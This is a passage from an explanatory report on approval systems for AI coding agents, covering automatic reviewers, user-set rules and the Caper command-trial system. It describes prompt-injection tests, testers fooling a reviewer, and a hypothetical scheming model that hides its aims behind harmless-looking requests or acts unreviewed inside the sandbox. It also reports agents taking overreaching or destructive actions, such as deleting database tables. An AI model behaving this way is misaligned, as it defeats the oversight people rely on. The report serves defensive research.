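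These rates are compatible with the 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately made authorisation hard to judge, while Anthropic collected cases from ordinary work. The 81.0% may overstate how much harm escapes review in practice, because the test used files to stand in for live systems. Editing a local list of jobs would not usually cancel anything on a company's servers. The finding about ambiguity is more worrying, since real users often give vague instructions.

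Anthropic's targeted improvements reduced the miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%, though that figure includes the attacks Anthropic had used to make the improvements.

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection with 72 attacks, each run ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with OpenAI's reviewer. But these figures measure the agent and the reviewer together. Without any review, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so its reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol without restrictions was 19.03%, so OpenAI's reviewer made a larger difference. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

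The Codex figures in the table come from cases OpenAI created, because dangerous actions were too rare in its own work. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering to the injection test, the share the reviewer missed rose from 0.7% to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed these actions because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

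OpenAI also warns that automatic review does not protect against a *scheming* model, which hides its real aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. OpenAI's testers had already found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues therefore recommend additional safeguards, including monitoring the agent's reasoning.

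### Rules set in advance

Users can also decide in advance what an agent may do. In Yan's experiment with 113 people, described earlier, one group approved or refused every action and another first set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules. For a third group, a model let through eight of the assistant's 18 actions, all harmless, and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven overreaching ones.

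| | Approve every action | Approve what the model passes on | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Rules cut the number of prompts by 39%, but more overreaching actions went ahead. Users approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The small saving in time could be due to chance.

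This counts against the view that people review each request better when they get fewer requests. The group with the model's help is the better test, because everyone in it still saw all seven overreaching actions. Those actions made up 70% of their prompts, compared with 39% for the group asked to approve every action. Fewer prompts and a higher share of overreaching ones should both have helped, but this group did no better. The gap between 40% and 46% is small enough to be due to chance.

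The group that set rules did clearly worse than the group that approved everything, even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked. Yan added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger among the earlier participants, who were randomly assigned.

The experiment doesn't show why this happened. Some participants may have felt that their rules already protected them. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had said, before the task, that the assistant should never take. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so users' satisfaction with a permission system is a poor measure of its safety.

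The sessions were too short to show much about fatigue. Participants spent about two minutes on their decisions, while an agent's user may face hundreds of prompts a day. Cutting those prompts to a handful could still help, as Turan's simulation assumes. Yan's results suggest only that asking people less often does not by itself make them better judges.

A rule protects people when it decides a request in advance, and "ask" leaves the decision to the person each time. Every request to read private information in the experiment was overreaching, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything necessary. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. The others were reasonably cautious, since they couldn't know what the assistant would need, and "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions of other kinds. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient while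 still asking about new ones.

A program also has to recognise which rule applies. Yan matched actions to rules by hand for the experiment, but separately tested a model that sorted software tools by what they could do. In simulated bans on each kind of action, the model missed 14% of the tools that should have been blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

### Showing the reviewer what a command does

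A command's text may not reveal its effects. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on another file in the project, so in one folder it removes old build files and in another it removes the source code. They built a system called Caper that tries each command before deciding:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the isolated environment where the agent works.
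2. It runs the command there without network access and records changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, typically about 900 characters.
4. A model reads the report along with the command, the user's task and the conversation.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

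Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a program that secretly deleted or overwrote an important file. Each task had a second version with the same request and command but a harmless program.

| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
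| The same, plus the effects Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects, without the conversation | 1.0% | 0% |

Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A model given only the conversation and the command could prevent much of this harm, but only by also blocking most of the matching harmless tasks. Giving it predictions of the command's effects made it safer, but no better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. It could tell them apart once it was given the real effects.

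Caper did best when the model didn't read the conversation. The difference is only seven tasks, but it fits Anthropic's finding that its reviewer worked better with less to read. It also suggests that a reviewer doesn't need the agent's explanation if it has direct evidence of a command's effects. A new explanation doesn't change those effects, so comparing the reports on two submissions would help show whether the agent changed what it proposed to do or only how it explained it.

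Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 35.3% for the best of six existing systems. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, Caper allowed harm in 6.7% and the best existing system, Claude Code's automatic review, in 14.8%. The test used another company's model as the agent and one of OpenAI's as the reviewer, so it compares the designs but is weak evidence of how well the product Anthropic sells would perform.

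In one task, the user asked for a database update, but the agent's command also deleted three tables. Claude Code's reviewer allowed it. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update.

Caper covers only shell commands, and a trial run can miss harm. A malicious program might detect that it is in a sandbox and do nothing harmful until later, or an attacker might spread the damage over several innocent-looking commands. The tests didn't include attackers who adapted to Caper. Actions that depend on outside services are also harder to try safely, because restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or undo a payment.

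Wu and colleagues did not test Caper's reports on people, and other evidence suggests that a better description may not be enough. In Yan's experiment, people who answered every prompt approved 40% of the overreaching actions, even though the prompts were in plain language. A 900-character report also takes roughly half a minute to read, so reading one for each of OpenAI's 720 requests would take about six hours. People would have time to read them only for a few important decisions. Testing people on the matched twins would show whether the reports helped them recognise danger or just made them refuse more.

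### Which decisions still need a person

A person should decide what the user meant. An automatic reviewer can detect that a command deletes shared branches, but it may not be able to tell whether "clean up old branches" included them. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that automatic reviewers are especially weak at judging what a request covers. The agent should ask the user a question such as "Do you also want to delete these three branches that your colleagues use?" instead of showing a command to approve. The user can answer that without knowing how the command works.

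People also have to set the limits of the sandbox and the rules that no reviewer may override. These choices depend on which losses the organisation can tolerate. They come up rarely and don't hold up a task, so people have time to consider them.

High-stakes, irreversible actions should require approval from both a person and an automatic reviewer. Anthropic gives similar advice for production systems, but its experiment with testers is a reason not to rely on human review alone. The person should see the expected effects and have time to check them, and a refusal by the automatic reviewer should stand unless the person has information the reviewer lacked.

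For most other commands, asking a person adds little. Few users can tell from a line of code what it will do, and the evidence so far suggests that a sandbox and an automatic reviewer will stop more dangerous commands than a person will.
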